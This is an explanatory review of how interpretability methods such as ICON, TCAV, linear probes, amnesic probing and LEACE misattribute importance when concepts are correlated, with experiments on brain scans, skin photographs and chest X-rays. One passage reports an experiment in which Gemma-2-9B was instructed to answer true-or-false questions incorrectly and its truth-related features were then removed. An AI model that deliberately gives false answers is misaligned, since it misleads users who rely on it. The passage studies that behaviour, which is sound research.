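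The researchers made six versions of the simulation. At one extreme, the outcome depended on the confounders but not on the unrecorded signal; at the other, it depended mainly on the signal. For each version they trained 15 networks, using five layer widths and three random starts, for a total of 90. Each method then received 500 images and 30 concepts drawn from all the roles. The seven baselines were marginal R², unique R², Shapley, squared regression coefficients, linear probes, TCAV and pattern CAVs.

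Rane and colleagues scaled each method's scores and the true importances so that each set summed to 1, then took half the sum of the absolute differences as the error. An error of 0.34 means a method put 34% of the total importance on the wrong variables.

| Layer | ICON | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last hidden layer | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal R²) |
| Last hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.39 (unique R²) |
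| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 (unique R²) |

In the hidden layers, between 65% and 79% of each baseline's error came from the confounders and the merely correlated concepts. As the correlation between an irrelevant concept and its partner rose from 0 to 0.6, the concept's score rose 8- to 12-fold with linear probes and 8- to 16-fold with marginal R². With ICON, it rose by a factor of 1.0 to 1.2. This is the clearest evidence so far that the false credit predicted by the earlier derivation also appears in trained networks.

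Unique R² and the regression coefficients were not affected by the correlation either, but they gave irrelevant concepts three to seven times as much importance as ICON did, even when the correlation was zero. The likely reason is that each irrelevant concept raises R² slightly by chance in a sample of 500, and about 25 of the 30 concepts were irrelevant. ICON keeps only the strongest joint patterns between units and concepts, so most of this noise goes into its unexplained share.

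This would explain why ICON and unique R² perform equally well at the output. The output is a single unit, so there are no joint patterns to select, and the two methods differ mainly in how they divide shared variance. ICON's rule of crediting the strongest concept first brought no advantage there, so its lead in the hidden layers may come more from how it handles noise than from that rule. The paper compares ICON only with other complete methods, so it doesn't separate the two contributions.

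The effect of sample size fits this explanation. Rane and colleagues varied the number of images from 25 to 5,000, using 30 concepts each time. ICON's error levelled off at about 250 images, while unique R² needed about 5,000 to match it at the last hidden layer. They also varied the number of concepts from 5 to 100, using 500 images each time. At the last hidden layer, ICON's error stayed near 0.20, while the baselines' errors reached 0.40 to 0.85. An auditor with a few hundred annotated scans therefore has good reason to prefer ICON to unique R², though the choice matters much less with many thousands of scans.

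The true importances also show that a hidden-layer score measures what the layer contains, which can differ from what the network uses. The 13 concepts that are visible in the image but irrelevant to the outcome hold 72–84% of the true importance in the second-to-last hidden layer, but 1–2% at the output. Even a perfect decomposition of that hidden layer would therefore mostly list concepts that have little effect on the output. ICON's largest lead is in describing what a layer contains. At the output, where a score comes closest to measuring what the network uses, ordinary multiple regression did as well as ICON.

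### How far the simulation favours ICON

In ToyBrains, whenever two recorded concepts are correlated, at most one of them has an effect. It is then correct to give all the shared variance to the stronger one, provided they are ranked correctly in the sample. No two causes in the image are correlated. In a real cohort, however, sex, age, body size and blood pressure may all affect a scan, and they are correlated with one another.

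A unit that depends on two correlated causes shows what could change:

h = 0.5 · c₁ + 0.4 · c₂ + e,

where c₁ and c₂ have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The correlations with h are 0.74 and 0.70, so ICON enters c₁ first and gives it 0.548, leaving 0.102 for c₂. Unique R² gives them 0.160 and 0.102. The true importance, by the definition used in ToyBrains, depends on where the correlation comes from. If c₁ causes c₂, setting c₁ also changes c₂, and c₁ gets credit for both effects.

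| Source of the correlation | True share of c₁ | ICON | Unique R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something else causes both | 61% | 84% | 61% |
| c₁ causes c₂ | 77% | 84% | 61% |
| c₂ causes c₁ | 34% | 84% | 61% |

The auditor's data are identical in all three rows, so no method that uses only the data can be right in every row. ICON is closer to the truth than unique R² only when the stronger concept causes the weaker one. ToyBrains avoids the problem by making the causes independent, so its error figures can't be used to predict how ICON would rank correlated causes.

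Rane and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the comparison with probes and CAVs. The true importances and the regression-based scores are shares of variance, but probe and CAV scores are not, so part of the error of probes and CAVs comes only from this difference in scale. The rise in false credit is more reliable evidence because it compares each method with itself, though the exact multiple depends on how small the score was at zero correlation.

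### An artefact planted in photographs of skin

Rane and colleagues also planted a shortcut in real images. They took 24,536 photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC 2019 collection, leaving out those that already showed a microscope lens, and added an artificial lens artefact to some of the melanoma images. They trained ten VGG-16 image networks, raising the share of melanoma images with the artefact from 0% to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points. The audits covered 18 variables: nine diagnostic classes and nine artefacts, including natural ones such as rulers and plasters.

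To check how much each network relied on the lens, the researchers tested it on images with the artefact at the training rate and on the same images without it. Balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers averaged over the classes, differed by 0.2 percentage points for the network trained at 10% and by 7.0 points for the one trained at 90%. Only the melanoma images differ between the two tests, so the whole difference comes from one class out of nine. A 7-point difference in the average therefore corresponds to about 60 points in the share of melanomas recognised.

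The researchers then audited all ten networks with the same test images, in which 10% of the melanomas had the artefact. The share that ICON assigned to the lens at the output rose from about 0 to 43% of the total for the 18 variables. The raw scores of linear probes and pattern CAVs also rose, but mostly between the networks trained at 0% and 10%, so they responded to the shortcut but were a poor guide to its strength.

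ICON also showed where in the network the artefact mattered. Early layers of both the clean network and the one trained at 40% encoded the lens, as expected for a visible object. In the last few layers, the lens's share disappeared in the clean network but remained large in the one trained at 40%. Probes and CAVs showed only slight and inconsistent differences between the two networks.

In two further tests, the researchers kept the network fixed and raised a correlation in the auditing data. In one they scored the lens in the clean network, and in the other they scored a timestamp that appeared in none of the training images. With 18 variables, an even split would give each 5.6%.

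| Test | ICON | Linear probe | CAVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens in the clean network, correlation with melanoma raised from 0.30 to 0.94 | below 1% | rises to as much as 12% | high, with no steady trend |
| Timestamp in the network trained at 40%, correlation with the lens raised from 0.32 to 0.95 | below 1% | rises with the correlation | TCAV between 0.5% and 11%, pattern CAV about 9% |

The TCAV score for the timestamp swung across this range between neighbouring auditing datasets, so an auditor could have cleared or flagged the timestamp depending on which dataset they used.

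Rane and colleagues take zero as the right answer in both tests because the networks never saw the artefact in training. They can't have learned to associate a lens with melanoma, but the lens still changes the pixels and might change the output. Comparing the networks' outputs for the same photographs with and without the lens would measure any such change.

The tests also did not include a real shortcut that was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. They covered false positives at correlations of up to 0.95, but they covered detection of a real shortcut only at a correlation of 0.30 between lens and melanoma. A hospital might well audit a network using data similar to the network's training data, in which the shortcut and the diagnosis nearly coincide. ICON might then attribute the shortcut's effect to the diagnosis and miss the shortcut, as it did in the earlier example with sex and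 a disease score.

These percentages are shares of the variance that the 18 variables explain, which is often small. In every hidden layer, about 80% or more of the variance was unexplained, so a variable with 10% of the explained part accounts for at most about 2% of the layer's variance. At the output, the unexplained share was 55% for the clean network and 42% for the one trained at 40%. Because so much is unexplained, a near-zero score for each recorded artefact is weak evidence that the network is free of shortcuts.

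### Planted concepts and TCAV

Nicolson and colleagues built a dataset called Elements to test TCAV. Each image contains four objects, and each object has a colour, a shape and a texture. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles", so a network has to distinguish the concepts to be accurate. They trained networks on three versions of the dataset. In one, all combinations were equally likely. In another, only triangles could be red, but they could also have other colours. In the last, all triangles were red and no other shape was.

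The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the balanced version and slight positive similarity when only triangles could be red. When the two concepts always occurred together, their CAVs were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept. Nicolson and colleagues also computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". In the balanced version, only "striped" and "triangle" scored highly across several layers. When only triangles could be red, "red" also scored highly, even though colour is not part of the class definition.

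The researchers attribute the high score to entanglement, because the network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles among 5,000 test images. This shows that the network does not need red to recognise a striped triangle, but not that it ignores red. Every red object in this version is a triangle, so a network could use colour as additional evidence and still be right every time. Comparing the class scores for red and blue striped triangles would show whether the network does this.

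Elements also showed that the direction of a concept's influence can depend on the layer tested, a problem that has little to do with correlation. For the class "solid red squares", the TCAV score for "cross" indicated a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at another, although the classifiers behind the CAVs were more than 93% accurate at both. Across all concepts and classes, half the layers indicated a positive influence and half a negative one in 5.5% of cases. An auditor who tests a single layer would miss this conflict.

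TCAV performed better in a study by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays and added a hospital tag to every image in the pre-puberty class. They confirmed that the networks relied on the tag by adding it to images that a network had placed in another class. A network counted as reliant if more than 85% of these images moved to the pre-puberty class, and as normal if no planted signal moved 10% or more of the images to any class.

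TCAV detected reliance on the tag and on a pattern of stripes, and correctly found no reliance in the normal networks. It missed reliance on a blurred background, even when the researchers tested for blur. When they did not include the planted signal among the concepts, the scores of the other concepts did not distinguish a network that relied on it from a normal one. The study did not vary the correlation between concepts, so its low rate of false alarms does not contradict the results from Elements.

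Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend networks for use. Among participants who knew which artefacts to look for, only those shown TCAV scores tended to reject the network that relied on an artefact. When participants didn't know what to look for, no explanation method led them to reject it conclusively. TCAV is therefore more useful for checking a particular suspicion than for finding an unexpected shortcut.

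### Melanoma concepts that should be opposites

Nicolson and colleagues then re-examined a published use of CAVs in skin-cancer diagnosis. Nobody knows the right scores for this task, but some concepts are opposites, such as regular and irregular blood-vessel structures, which gives a partial check. The original images were not public, so they trained a new network on ISIC 2019. They took 12 clinical concepts from a second dataset with expert labels and labelled three possible confounders themselves: rulers, dark corners and dark borders.

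The classifiers for the clinical concepts were poor. Their accuracy was 50–65% with random images as negative examples, where 50% is guessing, and 60–75% with images that experts had marked as lacking the feature. But with the expert-marked images, the CAVs for opposite concepts often became the most similar to each other. For example, the CAV for regular vessels had a similarity of 0.11 with the CAV for irregular vessels, and zero or negative similarity with all the others. This is probably because both had the same negative examples, so each partly represented the difference between having visible vessels and having none.

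The TCAV scores did not reveal this problem. They were consistent across layers for many concepts, and irregular features scored highly for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues still concluded that the scores for the clinical concepts had no meaningful interpretation. Agreement with medical knowledge is a weak test of a concept score, because a wrongly labelled direction can also produce the expected score.

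The classifiers for the confounders were more accurate, at 80–90%, but their scores were mostly inconclusive. They gave only weak evidence that the network responded to dark corners. The score for rulers indicated a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at another. The ruler classifiers at those two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so an auditor would have no basis for choosing between the two results.

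### When the network itself merges two concepts

In the experiments so far, the confusion arose in the audit, but a network can also fail to learn the difference between two concepts. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, measured how strongly two concepts must be correlated for this to happen. They studied concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of annotated concepts and then predict the outcome from those predictions alone. Their training images showed two to four solid shapes, and they varied how often a torus (a ring) appeared together with an icosphere (a ball with flat triangular faces). They tested the models on images in which the shapes were uncorrelated.

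Accuracy for the torus stayed high at every correlation, but accuracy for the icosphere fell once the correlation reached about 0.9, or at lower correlations when there were fewer training images. At a correlation of 1, accuracy was 99.5% for the torus and 43.1% for the icosphere. When cubes and spheres always appeared together, accuracy fell to 66% for cubes and 78% for spheres. When cubes always appeared with cones, accuracy for cylinders also fell, to 81%, although cylinders were uncorrelated with either shape.

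A test set with the same correlations as the training data did not reveal the problem. Giving more weight in training to images that contained only one of the two shapes helped, raising accuracy for the icosphere from 72% to 81% at a correlation of 0.94.

Few pairs of variables in a biomedical cohort have correlations near 0.9. If that threshold carries over, networks trained on large cohorts can usually distinguish correlated variables, and false credit arises mainly in the scoring. That is encouraging for joint methods, because the scoring is the only part they can improve. But the comparison is loose, because Heidemann and colleagues trained their models to recognise each concept, and training a network only on a diagnosis does not reward it in the same way for keeping two concepts separate.

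### From planted effects to real cohorts

Researchers can plant effects to test a method's specificity (whether it gives a near-zero score to a variable that the network ignores) and its dose response (whether the score rises as the network relies on the variable more). Real cohorts rarely allow either test, because researchers can't set the true reliance to zero or increase it in known steps. The ISIC experiment supports ICON over probes and CAVs on both tests, at least for a distinct artefact that the auditor has recorded without error.

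A real shortcut may not behave like a pasted lens. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) raises this concern about SimBA, a tool that generates artificial brain scans by deforming an average brain. The user chooses one region to carry the disease and another to carry the bias. The resulting subgroups are hypothetical, and the survey notes that the features that distinguish real social groups are often complex, interrelated or unknown. A difference between the sexes, for instance, may be spread over the whole brain and overlap with the effects of body size and age.

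An auditor can test explanation methods against a known answer by planting an effect in the cohort's own records. The auditor keeps the real table of concepts, with its correlations and missing values, and generates an artificial unit that depends by known amounts on a few concepts, for example on sex and blood pressure but not on income. Running each method on this unit shows how much of the effect it wrongly attributes to income under the cohort's correlations, and whether it still detects both sex and blood pressure. The test takes minutes and needs no new images. It cannot show whether the network encodes the concepts as simply as the artificial unit does.

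## Experiments that remove a concept or retrain the model

To test directly whether a network uses a concept, an auditor can remove the concept from the activations, alter it in the image, or train a new network that encodes it less, and then observe the effect on the output. Any change in the output must come from the intervention, so the test seems conclusive.

It is hard to know which concepts an intervention changed. An auditor can paste a ruler into a photograph, but income and age have no known location in the image or the network. The auditor has to find them with a probe, an image generator or further training. All of these learn from data in which the concepts are correlated, so an intervention meant to change one concept may change several.

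### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested which grammatical properties the language model BERT uses to predict words. They removed one property at a time from the last layer by iterative null-space projection:

1. Fit a linear probe for the property, with weights w.
2. Subtract from every activation vector the part that lies along w: h ← h − (w · h / w · w) w. The value of w · h is now zero for every sample, so this probe can no longer tell them apart.
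3. Fit a new probe to what remains. It may find the property along another direction, which is removed in the same way.
4. Stop when the newest probe is within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label.

For a property with many values, each round removes one direction per value. The rest of the network then predicts words from the altered activations, without retraining. If its predictions get worse, the property appears to matter for predicting words.

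Almost any damage to a layer makes predictions somewhat worse, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They also gave the network the correct value of the property as an extra input and retrained its final step. If accuracy recovers, removing the property is enough to explain the drop.

Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly. (It could see the words in its input.)

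| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

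Probes identified the ends of phrases with 83% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the same answer, yet removing this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with how much removing the property hurt predictions, though six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relation. In a harder version of the test, which hid the word to be predicted, removing phrase ends lowered performance by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions, so BERT may use phrase ends slightly in that setting.

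The random control weakens one of the positive results. Removing grammatical relations took 738 directions out of a layer with 768 units, and random removal did nearly as much damage. With hidden words, it did exactly as much. The result for coarse parts of speech is stronger, because removing the property lowered accuracy by 32 points and random removal lowered it by only about 4.

Elazar and colleagues caution that their probes can rely on any feature that correlates with the labels, so the method removes only an approximation of the property.

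### When removing income deletes sex

Suppose a single activation carries a person's sex and nothing else, h = s, and income again has a correlation of 0.5 with sex. A linear edit can only rescale and shift the activation, to p · h + b. The covariance of the result with income is 0.5p, and a linear probe can predict income unless this is zero. Removing all linear trace of income therefore requires p = 0, which makes the activation the same constant for everyone and erases sex too. If the network predicts a diagnosis from sex, it now fails completely, and the auditor wrongly concludes that it used income.

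Removing random directions as a control does not expose this error in a wide layer. If the layer has 99 other units with unrelated information, erasing income still deletes the sex unit, while removing a random direction takes away only about 1% of that unit's variance. Giving income back to the retrained final step is a better control, but only when the correlation is weak. The final step could recover 25% of the variance in sex from income at a correlation of 0.5, and 90% at 0.95. The near-complete recovery at 0.95 would look like confirmation that the network had used income.

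In this example the damage is unavoidable because the layer does not represent income separately. Kumar and colleagues proved that projection can also cause damage when the layer stores the concept and the task in separate units. Their Theorem 3.2 starts from the finding that a max-margin probe for the concept may put weight on correlated task features. The first projection then mixes the two sets of features, and later projections cannot undo this. If the probe puts all its weight on the task features, the projection damages them and leaves the concept intact. Each further projection along a new direction shrinks the activations, so after enough rounds nothing may be left.

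The earlier four-sample example with gender and profession illustrates the mixing. The best probe for gender weighted gender and profession 2 to 1. Projecting out its direction gives

new profession feature = 0.8 · profession − 0.4 · gender.

The attempt to remove gender has made a fair classifier unfair. The classifier used only the profession feature before, but now its output also depends on gender. For two people with the same profession value of 0.5 but gender values of 1 and −1, it gives 0 and 0.8, respectively.

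Kumar and colleagues tested the theory on text classifiers whose training samples all had the same value of the concept. The concept could not help these classifiers predict the label, so removing it should leave their accuracy unchanged. The four tasks, with the concept in parentheses, were to detect number words in a synthetic dataset (sentence length), contradictions between two sentences (negation words), mentions of other users in tweets (the writer's gender) and the sentiment of tweets (the writer's race).

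They varied κ, the share of samples on which the task label and the concept label agree. A κ of 0.5 means no association and 1 means perfect association. If both labels are evenly split, a κ of 0.8 corresponds to a correlation of 0.6.

At every κ above 0.5, projection eventually reduced the contradiction classifier to random guessing and both Twitter classifiers to less than 60% accuracy. The synthetic classifier's accuracy fell to 50% at every κ, and fell sooner when κ was higher. Since it fell even at κ = 0.5, many rounds of projection can destroy accuracy on a task even when there is no correlation.

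When the projection was stopped early, the synthetic classifier, which had ignored sentence length, became dependent on it. At κ = 0.8, by the time accuracy dropped, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25%, more than before the projection. Under amnesic probing, the drop in accuracy would count as evidence that the original classifier used length.

### Later erasure methods

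*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that erases a concept in one step. The paper proves that linear classifiers can predict the concept no better than a constant guess exactly when every unit has zero covariance with it. Of all linear edits that remove this covariance, LEACE changes the activations least on average.

Iterative projection took 20 rounds and removed 360 dimensions from BERT to erase parts of speech, yet left the property partly detectable, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The damage was greatest at layer 6 with iterative projection and at layer 11 with LEACE, so an auditor's conclusion about where BERT uses parts of speech would depend on the erasure method. LEACE can preserve much of the correlated information in a wide layer. After it erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, a classifier still predicted people's professions with 77.3% accuracy, down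 from 79.3%.

But LEACE cannot rescue the single activation, since no linear edit can. It also has trouble when sex and income have a unit each. Iterative projection with least-squares probes would delete the income unit in the first round and the sex unit in the second, because sex alone still predicts income. LEACE gives

sex unit → sex − 0.5 · income
income unit → 0.

The edited sex unit is uncorrelated with income and still explains 75% of the variance in sex. But a network that used only sex would lose some accuracy, and the erasure would make its output depend on income for the first time, falling as income rose among people of the same sex.

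*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that this conflict arises whenever a yes-or-no task is associated with a yes-or-no concept. If erasure removes all linear trace of the concept from the whole dataset, any linear score that still predicts the task must depend on the concept among people with the same task label. A score that detects a disease will normally be higher, on average, in a group where the disease is more common. Erasure makes the group averages equal, so the score has to shift down for that group to offset its higher disease rate.

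They used 19,237 chest X-rays to measure how much erasing a correlated concept reduces task performance. The task was to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the erased concept was the presence of a chest tube, which treats it. Tubes were present in 39% of the images with pneumothorax and 1% of the others. A linear classifier using representations from a network trained on chest X-rays detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.907. After LEACE erased the tube concept from the representations, a refitted linear classifier reached only 0.731, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. A small neural network still reached 0.897, so most of the task information survived in a form that the linear classifier could not use.

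He and colleagues then removed only the differences between people with the same diagnosis. This avoided about three quarters of the loss, giving a linear AUC of 0.865. They did this to protect patients' privacy, but the idea also suits an audit. Removing only the income differences among people of the same sex would leave the single activation unchanged. In the two-unit layer, it would leave the sex unit unchanged and replace the income unit with the income expected for each person's sex.

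Like a joint regression, this conditional erasure handles only the correlates that the auditor has recorded and holds fixed. It also needs enough people with each combination of the concept and those correlates. Only about 100 of the X-rays used to fit the erasure showed a tube without pneumothorax, so the estimate for that group was imprecise. SPLINCE, another variant, does not need such groups because it preserves the covariance between the activations and the task, but He and colleagues proved that it has the same conflict as LEACE. In the X-ray test, linear classifiers refitted after SPLINCE and after LEACE scored within 0.009 of each other.

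Erasing a whole direction also doesn't show which part of it the model uses. Tiwari and colleagues studied this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model they instructed to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, and removed 16 features at a time. Removing the 16 features most aligned with a truth probe changed 6% of the answers. Removing a set that ranked highly for both alignment and the output's sensitivity to them changed 12%, and removing a random set changed 1%. Removing the whole probe direction changed 18%, so the direction as a whole did affect the output.

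Even the more effective features may not represent truth. When Tiwari and colleagues removed them in a test with 800 statements, 86 answers changed from true to false and only 4 from false to true, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The same changes would occur if the features merely made the model more likely to answer "true". The experiment covered one model and one layer, and did not vary the correlation between concepts.

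### Changing the image

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, moved the intervention to the input. For a concept that is either present or absent, they define

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(concept = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(concept = 0)],

where f(I) is the network's output for image I. The definition assumes that the concept can change while all the others stay the same, which fails if, for example, two concepts exclude each other.

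They demonstrated the measure on a network that classified bars as horizontal or vertical. In the training images, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Recolouring a bar did not change the network's classification, so the causal concept effect of colour was zero, although colour's TCAV score was 1.

Age and sex are much harder to edit than the colour of a bar. For such concepts, Goyal and colleagues trained an image generator that takes the concept as an input, then compared the network's outputs for pairs of generated images. They warn that the generator, like any other model, can learn the same correlations and may add cars when asked for bicycles. Similarly, a generator that makes a brain look older might add signs of high blood pressure. The auditor would then not know whether the apparent age or the signs of high blood pressure had changed the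 network's output.

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses concept vectors to suggest what to edit. It studies models that take images and text and answer in words. A separate image-and-text model scores how well each image matches each of up to 20,000 words, so nobody has to annotate the images. For each word, a ridge regression predicts these scores from the studied model's activations, which gives a concept vector. The word's importance is the average rate at which the log-probability of an answer such as "malignant" changes along that vector. The researchers repeat the analysis on resampled images and apply a Bonferroni correction.

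Each regression contains only one concept, so the method does not adjust for correlated concepts. As with TCAV, the significance test does little to detect a vector that mixes two of them.

In a test with artificial images, one feature always indicated the right answer, while a second had a correlation of −0.8 with the first in training and about 0.6 in the auditing images. Janizek and colleagues expected the second feature to have a negative effect. Despite the correlation in the auditing images, visual concept ranking gave it a negative score in 92% of cases, compared with 18% for simple correlation with the output. However, the test checked only the sign of the score, not whether a feature that the model ignores would score near zero. In a separate test of eight pairs of features, the method failed for the two that concerned an object's position in the image.

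The researchers mainly applied the method to photographs of skin, using versions of OpenFlamingo, an open model released in 2023. "Tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin) were among the words that raised the probability of "malignant". The highest-scoring images showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark a lesion for biopsy, rather than tattoos or purpura. The researchers then added purple dots to generated images of plain skin. With no worked examples in the prompt, the dots raised the probability of "malignant" for both light and dark skin. With examples, they did so only for dark skin, as the concept scores had predicted.

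The dots are much stronger evidence than the ranking because the images were otherwise the same. Comparing plain skin with faces and scalps is less exact, since a face differs from a patch of skin in many ways. In chest X-rays, "wiring" ranked among the top concepts for telling normal from abnormal, and the highest-scoring images showed pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. Janizek and colleagues call this an obvious shortcut, but patients with such devices also tend to be sicker, so the concept score alone cannot show whether the model relies on the wires or on visible disease. Adding or removing wires in the same X-ray could test this.

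### Retraining with more or less of a concept

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, varied how strongly networks encode age. Their networks detected fluid around the lungs (effusion) in chest X-rays and had a second output that predicted the patient's age. The researchers multiplied the age output's contribution to the updates of the layers shared by both outputs by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the shared layers encode age more strongly, and a negative one makes them encode it less strongly. With a factor of zero, the network learns only to detect effusion.

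They trained 125 networks, five for each of 25 factors. They then froze each network and fitted a new age predictor to its last hidden layer. The predictor's average error in years measured how well the network encoded age. They measured unfairness by how much the true and false positive rates varied with age. If networks that encode age less are also fairer, the method attributes some of the unfairness to shortcut learning.

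To check the method, the researchers made two more datasets by leaving out selected patients. One had a larger age gap between patients with and without effusion, and the other had no age gap.

| Training data | Age gap | Rank correlation of age error with unfairness | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Balanced | removed | 0.12 | 0.22 |

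The relation was strong only where the researchers had strengthened the link between age and disease. Measuring how well the networks encoded age was not enough to detect this. Among networks with an age error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance differed by about 47% per decade of age after training on the biased data, but by only 1.6% after training on the balanced data.

In another dataset, networks that detected an enlarged heart were less fair when they encoded race more strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.47. Some of the fairer networks were as accurate as the original. In the acne data, patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than those with other skin conditions. The networks encoded age and were unfair, but the rank correlation was only −0.18 (p = 0.07), and Brown and colleagues conclude that shortcut learning did not seem to be the cause. But −0.18 is close to the −0.22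 that they counted as shortcut learning for effusion in the original X-rays. The p-values also depend on the number of networks, so training more could make a weak relation significant.

Correlation can affect this experiment too, because training that removes information about age may also remove information about heart size, frailty or anything else that predicts age. Any of these losses could explain a gain in fairness. In the original X-rays, networks that encoded age less were slightly fairer but also detected effusion less well, which suggests that they had lost some useful signs of disease. The negative factors are a form of adversarial training, and Kumar and colleagues found that such training can make a text classifier start using the concept that the training was meant to remove. Brown and colleagues reduced this risk by measuring age encoding and unfairness after training, but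 they did not measure what else had changed.

### Choosing an intervention

| Method | What it changes | What it assumes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative null-space projection | Activations, along many probe directions | Each probe direction represents only the concept | Concept labels, no retraining |
| LEACE | Activations, along as few directions as possible | What the network uses is uncorrelated with the concept | Concept labels, no retraining |
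| Conditional erasure | Activations, within groups | The groups account for all relevant correlates | Labels for concept and groups, enough people in each combination |
| Causal concept effect | The image | The concept can change alone | Exact edits, or labelled images to train a generator |
| Visual concept ranking | Activations, by a very small step | The concept vector represents only the concept | A few hundred unlabelled images, access to gradients |
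| Shortcut testing | Training | Training can alter the concept without its correlates | Labelled training data, 125 networks in Brown and colleagues' design |

Editing the image is the best choice for an artefact that someone can draw or paste, because it needs few images and the auditor can see what changed. Editing is harder for a variable such as income. A brain scan reflects income only through traces of health, diet, education and so on, so it is unclear what an edit should change and what it should leave alone. For such variables, the auditor has to work with the activations or retrain the network, and correlation causes the most trouble for both methods.

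Kumar and colleagues suggest a check that applies to any removal method. The auditor trains a second classifier on people who all have about the same income, so that income does not help it predict, and then removes income from both classifiers. If the second classifier's accuracy drops as much as the first's, the drop is not evidence that the first classifier used income.

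## Evidence from brain-imaging cohorts

Even without known right answers, researchers can measure how closely the recorded variables in a cohort are related, audit a network, and check the audit with a different kind of test. UK Biobank suits this work because it combines tens of thousands of brain scans with many other facts about each person.

### Correlated variables in UK Biobank

In *Confound modelling in UK Biobank brain imaging* (2021), Alfaro-Almagro, McCarthy and colleagues examined data from 39,694 participants. They correlated 3,913 brain measures, such as the volume of a brain region, with 7,247 other variables, including body measurements and cognitive test scores. Of the 28 million pairs, 1,665,274 were significant after a Bonferroni correction. They then used linear regression to remove the part of each variable that a set of possible confounders could predict, and counted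 the significant pairs again.

| Confounders removed | Number of variables | Significant pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,665,274 |
| Main components of the full set | 29 | 984,142 |
| Conventional set | 29 | 105,122 |
| Full set | 602 | 53,995 |

The conventional set consists of age, sex, head size, imaging site, head motion and scan date, plus a few squares and products. Removing the effects of these variables eliminated 94% of the significant correlations. The full set adds variables such as the position of the scanner table, the replacement of scanner parts and the time of day, and removing their effects too roughly halved the number of correlations that remained. The choice of variables clearly mattered, since 29 components summarising the full set eliminated far fewer correlations than the 29 conventional variables.

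Alfaro-Almagro and colleagues infer that about half of the correlations that survive the conventional adjustment may not be meaningful. They also warn that they have no ground truth to check this against. A correlation can disappear because the adjustment removed either shared noise or real signal.

Some confounders are hard to guess. For example, certain measures of resting brain activity rose and fell about six times over the working day. Participants go round the imaging centre in groups of three, so one person reaches the brain scanner straight after exercise and another after lying still in the heart scanner. Alfaro-Almagro and colleagues suggest this rotation may explain the pattern.

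The 30 concepts that Rane and colleagues used are a small selection from these records, but they are also correlated with one another. Age had a correlation of about 0.4 with systolic blood pressure and about 0.3 with sex and with household income. The self-reported mental health items were strongly correlated with one another. Some pairs may be nearly redundant. *A comprehensive analysis of APOE genotype effects on human brain structure*, another UK Biobank study, found a correlation of −0.91 between the positions of the scanner table and the head along the scanner, and kept only one of the two. Rane and colleagues included both, although at that correlation each would explain 83% of the other's variance.

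Researchers do not agree on which variables to adjust for. Hyatt, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *The quandary of covarying*, reviewed two years of *NeuroImage* articles that related psychological variables to brain structure. The 68 statistical models in these articles used 37 different sets of covariates, with between 0 and 14 variables in each. They then used data from the Human Connectome Project, an American brain-imaging study, to test how common sets of covariates affected the relations of personality, psychiatric symptoms and cognitive tasks to the volume of grey matter in each brain region. Some sets hardly changed the results, while others changed them substantially. According to *Nothing to see here*, a review of research on personality and the brain, adding head volume markedly changed which relations were significant. An auditor who uses a joint method must also choose which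 concepts to include, because each concept's score depends on the other concepts in the model.

### Scanner strength and childhood maltreatment

In 2022, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues described a network that had learned to recognise the scanner instead of the disease. The scans came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large research cohort. According to *DeepRepViz* (Rane, Kim and colleagues, 2024), most participants with Alzheimer's disease were scanned on a 3-tesla machine and most controls on a 1.5-tesla machine (the tesla is a unit of magnetic field strength). The network classed everyone with a 3-tesla scan as high risk.

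The output of such a network follows field strength exactly and the diagnosis only partly. If the auditor has recorded field strength, both a univariate score and ICON will rank it above the diagnosis. If not, the auditor will see only that the output agrees fairly well with the diagnosis. The most useful people to test are patients with a 1.5-tesla scan and healthy people with a 3-tesla scan, because the network misclassifies all of them.

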